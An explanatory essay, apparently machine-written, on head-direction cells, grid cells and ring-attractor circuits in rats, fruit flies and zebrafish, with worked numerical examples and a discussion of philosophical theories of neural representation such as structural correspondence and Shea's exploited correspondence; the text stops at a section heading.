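# Ring attractors, head-direction cells and grid codes: what they show about reading content off neural manifolds

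## Head-direction cells, grid cells and the idea of a neural manifold

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when an animal's head points in one particular direction. A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many places in a room, and those places form a triangular lattice. Neuroscientists discovered both in rats, and they commonly say that the cells represent direction and position. Recordings from many such cells at once have since shown that the joint activity of head-direction cells moves around a closed loop as the animal turns, and that the joint activity of grid cells moves over a doughnut-shaped surface as it walks. Philosophers disagree about what justifies inferring from this geometry that a brain state has a particular meaning, such as "facing north-east".

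### A cell for one direction

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. In 1984 James Ranck gave a preliminary report of neurons in the rat whose firing rate depended on the direction of the head. Taube, Muller and Ranck described them fully in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats* (1990). The postsubiculum is a small area of cortex near the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in spatial memory.

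The researchers threw food pellets into a grey cylinder 76 cm across to keep the rats moving. A white card on the wall was the only deliberate landmark. Each rat carried two coloured lights on its head, 8 cm apart, and an overhead camera located both lights 60 times a second. The line between them gave the direction of the head. After eight minutes, the researchers split the full circle of head directions into 6-degree bins and, for each bin, divided the number of spikes by the time the head had spent pointing that way. A plot of this firing rate against direction is the cell's tuning curve.

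The curve for one of their cells peaks at 118.5 degrees, the cell's preferred direction, where the fitted rate is 80.2 spikes per second. On either side the rate falls in a nearly straight line, and the fitted lines reach zero at 63.5 and 164.6 degrees. The cell is almost silent over the rest of the circle. Of the 239 neurons in the sample, 61 behaved like this. In the 24 that the team measured in detail, the active range averaged 83 degrees and the preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle. The cells were not arranged in the tissue by preferred direction. Two neurons on the same electrode had preferred directions 96 degrees apart in one case and 150 degrees apart in another.

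A cell could also produce such a curve by responding to the sight of the white card, or to a spot on the floor where the rat tends to face one way. To check, Taube and colleagues divided the floor into twelve parts and drew a separate tuning curve for each. The preferred direction hardly changed, so arrows drawn along it from different parts of the floor run parallel. If the cell had been responding to the card, the arrows would have converged on it. The preferred direction also stayed the same whether the rat was eating, running or sitting still, and whichever way its trunk pointed. Head direction was by far the main influence on firing, though one cell fired faster near part of the wall and rates rose slightly with running speed.

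### A cell for many places

*Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) reported the discovery of grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Earlier work had shown that neurons there fire in several separate patches of a box, but the boxes were too small to show any order in the patches. The group therefore let rats run in a circular enclosure two metres across. For each neuron, they traced the rat's path, marked where the neuron spiked, and turned the marks into a map of firing rate by location.

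The patches lay at the corners of equilateral triangles that tiled the whole floor. To test how regular the tiling was, the researchers slid each map across a copy of itself and noted the shifts at which the two matched. In a perfect triangular lattice, the six nearest matches are all the same distance away and 60 degrees apart, and the data came close to that. The average distance ranged from 39 cm in some cells to 73 cm in others, but the distances within one cell's grid varied by only about 3 cm. Neighbouring cells had lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different phases, meaning that the lattices were shifted sideways relative to one another. A handful of neighbours could therefore cover the floor together. The discovery won May-Britt and Edvard Moser a Nobel Prize in 2014 (Simons Foundation, *Searching for Shapes in Neural Activity*).

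Nothing on the floor of the enclosure has a triangular pattern, so the pattern has to come from the brain. When Hafting and colleagues switched off the lights, the grids kept their spacing, though in most cells the corners blurred or moved a little. They took this as a sign of path integration, which means updating an estimate of heading or position by summing one's own movements. For heading the sum is

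θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ ω(s) ds,

where θ is the estimated direction of the head and ω is the speed at which the head is turning. A rat that starts out facing north, turns 70 degrees clockwise and then 25 degrees back should end with an estimate of 45 degrees, which is north-east. If its sense of turning registers the first movement as only 60 degrees, the estimate ends at 35, and it stays 10 degrees out until something corrects it. Position works the same way, except that each step has to be added in the direction the animal was moving, so an error in heading becomes an error in position too.

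Some evidence suggests that rats need the entorhinal cortex to navigate by their own movement. *Grid cells and cortical representation* (2014) cites experiments in which rats with damage there could not find their way back to a refuge without other cues. Such damage destroys many kinds of cell along with the grid cells, so the result is stronger evidence that rats need the region than that they need grid cells. Grid firing also does not always persist in darkness. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites later work in which the loss of visual input strongly impaired it.

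### How firing rates make a loop

The firing rate of a single head-direction cell is usually consistent with two head directions. Suppose the cell that prefers 118.5 degrees is firing at 40 spikes per second, half its peak. The head may then be at about 91 degrees, on the rising side of the cell's tuning curve, or at about 142, on the falling side. A second cell with a different preferred direction can distinguish between the two.

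Take three imaginary neurons, A, B and C, that prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees, measured clockwise from north. Each fires at 60 spikes per second in its preferred direction, and its rate falls in a straight line to zero 120 degrees away on either side. (These curves are wider than a real cell's, because three neurons with a range of 83 degrees would leave gaps in which all of them were silent.) As the head turns through a full circle the rates are:

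| Heading | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (north) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° (north-east) | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 120° | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 180° (south) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 240° | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 300° | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 360° (north) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If each neuron has its own axis, like length, width and height, each row of the table becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Population activity means the firing rates of many neurons at one moment, treated as one point in a space with one axis per neuron. When the head faces north, the point sits 60 units out along A's axis. As the head turns clockwise, the point moves in a straight line to the same distance along B's axis, then to C's, then back to where it began. No two headings share a point. The last row of the table matches the first because 360 degrees is the same heading as 0, so the path is a closed loop.

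Neuroscientists would call that closed path a manifold, meaning the curve or surface that population activity traces out as the encoded variable takes all its values. It is a triangle here only because the tuning curves have straight sides and sharp peaks. Rounded tuning curves would give a rounded loop. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* distinguishes two ways of counting a manifold's dimensions. The embedding dimensionality is the number of axes needed to contain the shape. For this triangle it is two, because the three rates always add up to 60, which confines the path to a plane. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape, which is one for this triangle. With several hundred neurons, the loop may have a much larger embedding dimensionality and still have an intrinsic dimensionality of one.

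Real head-direction cells do produce such a loop. *Searching for Shapes in Neural Activity* describes 2019 work in which the theorist Ila Fiete and her collaborators showed that the activity of head-direction cells in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, stays on a one-dimensional ring. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports finding a one-dimensional structure with a single hole in recordings from foraging mice, using only the neural activity and no data on where the animals were looking. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports tuning curves recomputed with each moment's position on the ring in place of the animal's real heading. These curves were equivalent to the ones based on the real heading. Nothing about a plain ring marks one of its points as north, so someone has to line it up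 with the room.

The loop alone does not show that the neurons represent heading. In the example with A, B and C, it followed by arithmetic from the tuning curves, with no assumption about how the neurons are connected or whether anything receives their spikes. The readings from three light sensors fixed around the seat of a swivel chair would also trace a closed loop if the chair spun in a room with a lamp in the corner, yet nobody thinks the chair represents its heading. Many neuroscientists hold that the brain's ring differs from the chair's because the neurons' own connections keep the activity on it, an arrangement called a ring attractor, but that claim needs its own evidence.

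### What the experimenter can read

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. If a state of the brain represents something, the vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here a set of firing rates such as 37.5, 22.5 and 0 spikes per second, and it has a location in the skull. The content is how the state represents the world as being, here that the head faces north-east, and it can be true or false. A state misrepresents the world when its content is false. If the three neurons fire at these rates while the head faces north, and if that activity does mean "north-east", then the rat's brain has its heading wrong by 45 degrees.

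The argument depends on the second "if" in that sentence. Someone could reply that the activity has no meaning to get wrong, and that it merely correlates with north-east on most occasions but not on this one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, explain why correlation alone cannot answer this objection. In their example, a person puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for something on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are. But a measure of how much information the person's visual states carry would not detect this error, because those states depend on the scene as reliably as before. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, likewise contrasts "merely representing" with a robust notion of representation, associated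 with Jerry Fodor, that allows for misrepresentation.

To decode a heading, an experimenter records the neurons while a camera tracks the rat's head. From the two records she builds a table like the one above, or a statistical model that does the same job, and then tests it on new activity. For rates of 37.5, 22.5 and 0, the model returns 45 degrees. This matches the camera's record, so she writes that the rat's brain represents north-east. But the match doesn't show whether anything in the rat uses this activity as a sign that its head faces north-east. The experimenter had a camera to help her build the table, while a neuron further along in the rat's brain receives only the spikes. That neuron can't use the heading unless its connections do the same job as the table.

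Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, distinguish between containing information and representing it. A decoder that succeeds on fresh data shows that the region contains the information. If the decoder is simple enough, such as a weighted sum of firing rates, it also shows that a single downstream neuron with the right inputs could extract it. But they say the activity represents the heading only if it serves the function of conveying that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A recording can show that a neuron could extract the heading, but showing that later regions use it usually requires changing the activity and seeing whether the animal sets off in the wrong direction.

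*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes three properties of a neural response. A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about it, specific if it seldom varies unless that feature changes, and functional if it makes the information available to other processes, such as those that issue motor commands. In 1990, Taube and colleagues showed that the cells they recorded are sensitive to head direction, and their tests with location and behaviour gave good evidence that the cells are specific to it. They did not test whether the rat uses the cells to steer.

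The same question arises for artificial networks. Researchers have found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in calendar order on circles inside language models. These circles are representations in the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues distinguish, which requires only that activity in a network's inner layers depend on the input. Whether they represent weekdays in a sense that allows for error is as open as it is for the rat's ring, and a language model has no head direction to compare them with.

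## How a ring of neurons stores and updates a heading

The readings from the three light sensors on the swivel chair trace a loop only while the lamp is on. When the lamp goes off, all three readings fall to zero and no longer indicate the chair's direction. Head-direction cells, however, keep firing in the dark. A ring attractor would explain this. It is a recurrent network, meaning that its neurons send signals back to one another, and its stable states form a closed loop, so it can hold any angle without a signal about direction. The network may still need a steady drive that is the same for every neuron.

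### One bump that can rest anywhere

We can picture the neurons in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Each neuron excites those with similar preferred directions and inhibits the others. If a few neighbours fire slightly faster than the rest, they excite one another and suppress the others until the neurons on the far side of the circle stop firing. This leaves a single patch of high activity, called a bump, whose position on the ring encodes the heading. Two bumps cannot last, because each inhibits the other. Since the strength of a connection depends only on the angle between two neurons, a bump that can rest at one position on the ring can rest at any other.

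Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, express this in one equation for each of N neurons:

τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)] r_k + c

Here h_j is the total input to neuron j, θ_j is its preferred direction, and c is the constant steady drive. The firing rate r_k of neuron k equals its input when that input is positive and is zero otherwise. The term −h_j makes the input leak away over a time τ unless other neurons replace it. The bracket contains the connection strengths. J_E sets how strongly they depend on the angle between two neurons' preferred directions, and J_I, which is negative, adds the same inhibition everywhere.

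Take an imaginary ring of six neurons, 60 degrees apart, with J_E = 4, J_I = −1 and c = 20. A neuron's connection to itself then has strength +3. (In a real brain this would stand for connections within a group of neurons that share a preferred direction.) The connection to a neighbour 60 degrees away is +1, at 120 degrees it is −3, and at 180 degrees it is −5. Suppose the north neuron fires at 60 spikes per second and its two neighbours at 30. The north neuron receives (3 × 60 + 30 + 30)/6 = 40 from the ring and 20 from the drive, which makes 60, the rate it already has. The neuron at 120 degrees receives −50 from the ring, so it stays silent in spite of the drive. The pattern reproduces itself, and so does every row of this table:

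| Bump at | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15° | 60 | 43.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 30° | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 43.9 | 60 | 16.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of the table comes from a calculation called the population vector. Give each neuron an arrow that points in its preferred direction, make the arrow as long as the neuron's firing rate, and average the arrows:

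R cos ψ = (1/N) Σ_k r_k cos θ_k  and  R sin ψ = (1/N) Σ_k r_k sin θ_k

The angle ψ of the average arrow is the bump's position on the ring, and the arrow's length R measures how strong and concentrated the bump is. In the second row, the arrows add up to 90 units north and 24.1 units east, so ψ is 15 degrees.

With cosine connections, the neurons' wiring computes the same sum. The input that neuron j receives from the ring is J_I times the average firing rate, plus J_E R cos(θ_j − ψ). Each neuron therefore responds only to the population vector and the overall level of activity. Unlike in the case of the chair, an experimenter who computes ψ from a recording of such a network is computing a quantity that the network itself depends on.

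The connections restore the bump's shape if noise distorts it, but nothing moves the bump back if noise shifts it along the ring. This lets a ring attractor store any angle, but it also lets errors accumulate.

### Turning signals

Symmetric connections can store a heading but can't update it. To move the bump, Noorman and colleagues add a second set of connections with strength v sin(θ_j − θ_k), where v is a signal proportional to the speed of turning. If v is positive, each neuron gets extra excitation from neurons a little anticlockwise of it and extra inhibition from those a little clockwise. Summed over the ring, the extra input to neuron j is v R sin(θ_j − ψ), which is positive just clockwise of the bump and negative just anticlockwise of it. The bump therefore grows on its clockwise side, shrinks on the other, and moves clockwise.

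In a large ring, the equation gives the bump's speed as

dψ/dt = v / (τ J_E).

The bump's speed is proportional to the turning signal, so its change in position reflects the sum of turning over time, as path integration requires. If the constant of proportionality is wrong, the bump will fall behind the head or overtake it.

Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, describe two older proposals for how neurons could produce this push. In Zhang's, from 1996, the turning signal changes the strength of the connections within a single ring. In one from Skaggs and colleagues, from 1995, the connections stay fixed and two additional rings produce the push. Each of these side rings receives a copy of the bump and sends it back displaced, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The two pushes cancel when the head is still, but a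 turn makes one side ring more active, so its push outweighs the other's. This matches the equation above, because subtracting two cosine waves displaced by an angle d in opposite directions leaves a sine wave: cos(x − d) − cos(x + d) = 2 sin d sin x.

The two proposals predict different neural responses. Cells in the side rings must respond to both heading and the direction in which the head is turning, whereas the cells in Zhang's original scheme respond to heading alone.

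### The fly's compass

In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman found a ring in the fruit fly's brain that is visible under a microscope. They imaged neurons in flies that walked in place with their heads fixed. These neurons, now called compass neurons or E-PG neurons, have their input branches in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure near the centre of the brain. Each neuron covers one of 16 wedges of the doughnut. The neurons carried a protein that glows when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active. A single bright patch moved round the doughnut as the fly turned, and it kept following the turns in the dark.

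*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, by Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), identifies the neurons that move the bump of activity around the ring, called P-EN neurons. Green and colleagues described the same type that year. The compass neurons send their output to the handlebar-shaped protocerebral bridge. Given the wiring there, two copies of the bump should appear, one on each side of the bridge. P-EN neurons carry these copies back to the ellipsoid body but shift them relative to where the compass neurons started, clockwise from the left side of the bridge and anticlockwise from the right.

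When the fly turns left, the shifting neurons on the left side fire more and pull the bump clockwise. The bump moves the opposite way from the fly, just as a compass needle swings anticlockwise relative to a hiker who is turning clockwise. Turner-Evans and colleagues confirmed that the two sides respond to opposite turns. In recordings from 12 individual shifting neurons, the average firing rate was 5.6 spikes per second higher during fast turns in the preferred direction than in the other, though the cells varied widely. When the researchers blocked the shifting neurons' output, using a mutation that takes effect at warm temperatures, the activity of the compass neurons changed. This is stronger evidence of the shifting neurons' role than the match between their firing and the fly's turning.

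This is close to the design that Skaggs and colleagues had proposed for the rat more than twenty years earlier. In *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked what was the smallest input that would move the bump in a model ring of 25 neurons, measuring input by its squared size added up over time. That input was higher ahead of the bump and lower behind it, like the input the shifting neurons provide. Moving the bump also took by far the least input of any change to the network's activity. The theory predicts this, because the model's connections were nearly symmetric and so almost nothing resisted movement along the ring.

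Until researchers traced the synapses, the neurons could have been in the right places without being connected in the right way. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) describes a reconstruction of the circuit from electron-microscope images sharp enough to show single synapses. The team found connections suited to keeping a bump going in the dark, moving it when the fly turns, and tying it to what the fly sees. They also found connections that no model had predicted, between branches that both send and receive signals. It is unclear what these connections add to the circuit.

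### Writing a bump with light

Recordings of a bump of activity that tracks the fly's heading cannot show that the compass neurons sustain it. The ring attractor might lie elsewhere in the brain, and the compass neurons might only copy its state. A wiring diagram helps, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or whether the loops are strong enough to sustain activity. Settling the question requires changing the activity of the compass neurons directly. If they only copy a ring attractor elsewhere, the change should vanish as soon as the interference stops, because the attractor will overwrite it.

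Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, bred flies whose compass neurons carried a calcium indicator protein and a channel protein that activates the neuron when light strikes it. Each fly flew on a tether inside a cylinder of lights, and the scene turned as the fly tried to steer. The team first displayed a bright bar to produce a clear natural bump of activity in the compass neurons. Then they removed the bar and aimed a laser at one of eight places on the ellipsoid body for about a second.

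A new bump formed under the laser while the old one faded away. When the laser went off, the new bump settled at the brightness of a natural one and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The laser had no such effect in flies without the light-sensitive channel. The team discarded trials in which the laser failed to move the bump cleanly, so the result doesn't show how reliably a laser can create a new bump, only how the circuit behaves after one forms.

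Nothing the fly saw or did corresponded to the artificial bump, but the circuit kept it as it keeps a natural one. The compass neurons must therefore be part of the loop that stores the heading. This would be true even if they passed the change to a ring elsewhere, which then sent it back. They may not be the whole loop, and the shifting neurons probably take part too.

Kim and colleagues also tested why only one bump survives. A strong bump might suppress other bumps directly, or it might only block the visual signals that feed them. To create bumps that didn't depend on vision, the researchers stimulated two places at once with light, keeping the power fixed at one and increasing it at the other. Above some threshold, the second bump always extinguished the first, which suggests that bumps compete directly within the network.

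A ring attractor needs more than competition between neurons. In a simpler winner-take-all network, every neuron inhibits all the others equally. This network also keeps a single bump, but noise should make the bump vanish and reappear at a random distant place. In the dark, the flies' artificial bumps mostly slid to neighbouring places instead, as a bump does when neighbouring neurons excite one another.

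The team also measured the laser power needed to make a bump jump 90 degrees and 180 degrees. With cosine connections, the longer jump should need more power. They found no significant difference, and the power required matched a model in which excitation reaches only close neighbours and inhibition is equal everywhere else. The cosine equation is therefore a convenient approximation to the fly's circuit. Noorman and colleagues report that networks with other connection profiles can also hold a bump at any position if they are suitably adjusted.

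These experiments tested storage much more than updating. In darkness, the bump in a flying fly hardly followed the fly's attempts to turn, perhaps because the tethered fly lacked the normal signals from its halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation. The evidence that the ring sums turns comes from walking flies. In a supplementary test of whether the rest of the brain uses the bump, flies steering by a visible bar turned more than usual when the laser moved the bump.

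In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman, one of the senior researchers, calls the fruit fly result "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor". According to the article, scientists had no definitive evidence of where such cells might lie in the rat's brain.

### Fish and mammals

In 2023 Petrucco and colleagues described a ring of head-direction cells in the zebrafish hindbrain. Mei and colleagues reanalysed the data, which came from 27 immobilised fish whose tail movements showed which way they were trying to turn, and concluded that the one anatomical ring contains three functional rings whose cells are mixed together. Zhang's scheme had seemed a natural fit before this because the ring appeared to have no separate structures for shifting the bump.

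Their method relies on the difference between the two proposals. For each cell, they estimated how much its activity depended on heading, on turning speed regardless of direction, and on the direction of turning. They first tested this on fly data, where the correct classification is known from anatomy. About 80 per cent of the recording sites that the method assigned to the two sets of shifting neurons belonged there, compared with 25 per cent by chance. For the compass neurons, the figure was 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the fish, about a third of the head-direction cells preferred clockwise turns, a third anticlockwise turns, and the rest had no preference. A pair of side rings would produce equal numbers of cells with opposite preferences.

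The argument is indirect, because nobody has traced the connections between the three supposed rings. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that light from neighbouring neurons could have leaked into the measurements and made pure head-direction cells appear to respond to turning. They also cannot exclude a more elaborate version of Zhang's scheme, in which the turning signal both moves the bump and changes its height. Future tracing could test their model's prediction that the strongest connections between shifting cells join neurons whose preferred directions are slightly less than 180 degrees apart.

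All the fish's recorded ring cells are inhibitory, so they cannot excite their neighbours as the basic recipe requires. Instead, they inhibit the cells on the opposite side of the ring, while a steady drive from outside excites every cell. This can work because each neuron inhibits its neighbours less than it inhibits distant cells, as the six-neuron example shows. If J_I changes from −1 to −4, the connection strengths become 0, −2, −6 and −8, with no excitation left. If the drive also rises from 20 to 80, every row of the table still reproduces itself.

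Flies and zebrafish last shared an ancestor at least 550 million years ago. Mei and colleagues argue that if both use three rings, the design probably evolved twice.

The evidence is less direct for mammals. Head-direction cells lie in several connected regions, including the thalamus and the mammillary nuclei at the base of the brain, and according to Noorman and colleagues, researchers have not yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between the cells. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* describes mammalian recordings as consistent with attractor networks, but the evidence from the fly as more conclusive. Some cells in the rodent brainstem and in a bat's cortex combine heading with turning as side rings require, and Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that rats use the same design. Nobody has yet matched those cells to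 a traced circuit like the fly's.

### Why a small ring needs exact connections

The fly has only a few dozen compass neurons, and several of them share each preferred direction. Theorists long assumed that a ring attractor needs many neurons. In a ring as small as the fly's, the bump should drift to one of a few favoured headings when the fly stands still, stick during slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones.

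Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in flies walking on a floating ball in darkness. They compared the bump's position at the start and end of each pause longer than 0.3 seconds. The bump had usually hardly moved, and it did not tend to gather at particular headings. In several flies, it also moved at a consistent rate all the way round the ring. The rate was less consistent in other flies, but the setup may be partly responsible, since a fly with its head fixed does not sense its turns normally.

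To see how a small ring can manage this, suppose that something nudges the bump slightly clockwise. The active neurons on the clockwise side fire a little faster and those on the other side a little slower. The connections feed this difference back to the same neurons, multiplied by a factor

g = (J_E/N) Σ sin²(θ_k − m),

where the sum covers only the active neurons and m is the middle of the active group. If g is exactly 1, the feedback replaces what leaks away, and the bump stays where the nudge left it. If g is below 1, the bump slides back. If g is above 1, it slides further.

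In the six-neuron ring, three neurons are active at almost every heading, and their squared sines add up to 1.5. With J_E = 4, g is 4 × 1.5/6 = 1, so the bump can rest at any heading. With J_E = 3, g is 0.75 when the bump is centred on a neuron. When the bump is midway between two neurons, four neurons are active, their squared sines add up to 2.5, and g is 1.25. The bump then slides from the midpoints towards the neurons, so the ring can hold only six headings, and if the fly stopped at 20 degrees, the bump would drift to 0 degrees.

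The slide can be fast. Noorman and colleagues give its rate as (g − 1)/τ. If τ is 0.1 seconds and J_E is 3, a displacement of ten degrees from a resting place shrinks to about four degrees in 0.4 seconds. If J_E is 3.96, one per cent from the ideal value, the same slide takes ten seconds.

A large ring avoids the problem because its bump can change width almost smoothly. If J_E is 4, the bump covers half the circle; if J_E is 3, it widens to about 210 degrees, where g is again 1. A ring of six neurons can have only two, three or four active, and each number works with only one value of J_E (12, 4 and 2.4 respectively). A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such values, so this kind of connection needs at least four neurons. At each of these values, one neuron has to fall silent just as another becomes active. The table shows this at 30 degrees, where the neuron at 300 degrees has just reached zero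 and the one at 120 degrees is about to become active.

The margin of error around a given value of J_E and the ring's resistance to random noise both grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so small rings achieve this precision with less tolerance for tuning errors and noise. It is uncertain whether the fly depends on such exact tuning. Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of individual neurons, which their equation leaves out, may help hold the bump still.

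If the connections do have to be precise, something has to set them. Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* that specifying every strength in the genes would take an implausible amount of information, and they propose that young flies learn the strengths by looking around. In their simulation, each compass neuron receives visual signals on one part of its branches and signals from the ring and the shifting neurons on another. While the simulated fly can see, vision largely determines how fast the neuron fires. A learning rule compares that rate with the rate predicted from the other signals alone, and adjusts the connections carrying those signals to reduce the difference. After training, the network followed turns accurately in the dark at all the speeds flies normally reach, and its connections resembled those found by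 electron microscopy. If the proposal is right, a fly deprived of vision while its circuit develops should lose track of its turns in the dark. When the paper appeared, adult flies had shown no sign of this kind of learning, and nobody had looked for it in young ones.

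## What philosophers require before a neural state has a content

If someone built the six-neuron ring out of electronic parts, its bump could stay at 45 degrees for as long as the power was on, but nobody would think that the bump meant "north-east". The laser experiment shows that the fly's compass neurons help to hold an angle, but the electronic ring holds an angle too. Anyone who thinks that the fly's bump has a content therefore has to explain what else about the fly gives it that content.

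Philosophical accounts of what gives a neural state its content draw on five grounds: covariation, structural correspondence, intrinsic dynamics, downstream use, and a history of selection or learning. Most theories combine several of these because none is sufficient alone.

### Five grounds for content

Covariation is the regular link that an experimenter's decoding table records, such as a bump at 45 degrees whenever the head faces north-east. But in a room whose only landmark is a distant lamp to the north, a bump at 45 degrees also covaries with a lamp 45 degrees to the left of the nose, and with a certain pattern of light on the retina. Covariation doesn't determine which of these is the content. If the bump meant whatever it covaries with, error would also be impossible. Suppose the bump sometimes slips to 45 degrees while the head faces north. It would then mean "north-east, or north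 after a slip", which is true every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to things in the world that preserves a pattern of relations. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives an exact definition, which he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation between internal states and H a relation between things in the world. The two sides correspond if some function f takes the internal states onto the things in the world so that, for every pair of states,

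V(v_i, v_j) ↔ H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).

On the heading ring, the states are bump positions, V is "60 degrees clockwise of", and f takes each position to a heading. A bump at 120 degrees is 60 degrees clockwise of a bump at 60, and the matching headings differ by the same angle and direction. An observer can therefore work out a turn from two bump positions, which a list of unrelated pairings wouldn't allow. But correspondences of this kind are very easy to find.

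The third ground, intrinsic dynamics, separates the fly's ring from the light sensors on the swivel chair, because the bump can persist after the fly loses sight of a landmark. Most accounts require something like this of a representation. Facchin's example in *Neural Representations Unobserved* is a map of Tokyo, which is still a map of Tokyo when its owner is in Buenos Aires. But dynamics can't settle what the bump is about, because the ring attractor's equation would be the same if θ stood for the time of day. The body's daily clock also runs through a cycle, and Artiga points out that it can keep time for days without outside input.

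The requirement of downstream use is that the rest of the animal uses the neural state. In the fly, moving the bump with a laser changed how much the animal turned. For rats, Bechtel (2014), in *Investigating neural representations*, cites a 1997 experiment by Dudchenko and Taube in which the animals had to make a correct choice to earn a reward. The rats typically chose correctly if and only if their head-direction cells' preferred directions had rotated, although later studies from the same laboratory found a less consistent relation. Evidence of use rules out the possibility that only an experimenter could extract the information, but it doesn't show what the correct use would be. For example, a damaged fly that wants to go north might turn left by 90 degrees whenever its bump is at 45 degrees. This behaviour is consistent both with the bump now meaning "east" and with the fly misusing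 a bump that means "north-east".

A history of selection or learning can decide between otherwise equally good interpretations of a neural state. Perhaps the fly's ancestors found their way back to food more often when the bump moved in step with the head, or perhaps each young fly adjusts its connections until the ring's activity matches what the fly sees. Either history sets a standard for whether the ring is working properly, which makes error possible. But that history doesn't supply a content by itself, since evolution also shaped the heart, which can fail to pump blood without misrepresenting anything.

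### Why a matching structure is cheap

The mathematician Max Newman identified the problem with relying on structure alone in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. Newman answered that any collection of things has any structure one likes, provided it contains enough things. So if we know only that some relation with a given structure holds among the things, we know little more than how many there are.

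In the six-neuron ring, for example, we can pair the bumps at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees with Paris, Lima, Oslo, Cairo, Delhi and Perth. We can then let H be the relation that holds only from each city to the next in this list, and from Perth back to Paris. H holds from one city to another exactly when the second city's bump is 60 degrees clockwise of the first's. The ring therefore fully satisfies the definition, even though it has nothing to do with these cities.

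H was invented to fit, whereas "60 degrees clockwise of" is a real relation. Facchin sets aside invented mappings because they are unlikely to matter to a brain. This excludes the cities but leaves too many other candidates. The hours on a clock face, the months and the colours of the colour wheel all have a cyclic order that nobody invented for the purpose. Even a ring that certainly stands for headings can be mapped onto them in more than one way.

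### Exploited correspondence

Shea's solution, in a 2014 paper and his book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is to look at how the system uses the correspondence. A structural correspondence is exploited when the relation between the internal states causally affects later computation or behaviour, and the correspondence helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. A task must be an outcome that the system produces robustly, in varied circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised.

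The demand for an explanation rules out cities, months and colours as contents. Pairing bumps with Lima and Oslo, or with months or colours, explains nothing about how a fly gets back to its food, whereas pairing them with headings may explain a great deal.

Sensitivity excludes a different kind of case, in which the system does not use the internal relation. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it detects a hunting bat's ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. This relation corresponds to one between ultrasound and ordinary noise. If a drug then makes the cell fire 100 times faster instead, the cricket escapes as well as before, because it only needs to tell on from off. Artiga uses this to illustrate a test proposed by Shea and by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. There is evidence that a system exploits a correspondence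 if a better match between the internal and external relations makes success more likely and a worse match makes it less likely.

The heading ring does better than the cricket, at least in the dark, because path integration depends on the order of the states and not only on each state's link with a heading. Suppose the activity patterns for 60 and 180 degrees swapped meanings, and the steering circuit changed to match. In good light, familiar landmarks could keep resetting the bump, and the animal could manage with what is in effect a list of bumps and the right response to each. In darkness, the animal has only its last bump and its turning signal. The shifting neurons would still push the bump to the next place on the ring, so an animal that turned from north to 60 degrees would end up with the pattern that now means 180, an error of 120 degrees.

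Shea's condition requires more than this. The shifting neurons move the bump, but they don't respond to the relation between one bump and another. Artiga makes a similar distinction with bees. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar does well because the strength of the association matches a real regularity among flowers, though probably no part of the bee responds to that strength as such. A steering circuit would meet Shea's condition if it measured the angle between the present bump and a stored goal direction and turned the animal by that amount. Shea's favourite example is the rat's hippocampus, where cells that fire at particular places sometimes fire in sequence before the rat sets off. If the rat chooses the shortest route by comparing the lengths of these sequences, which Artiga presents only as a supposition, then something in its brain is sensitive to the relation between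 the cells.

### The network that holds the eyes still

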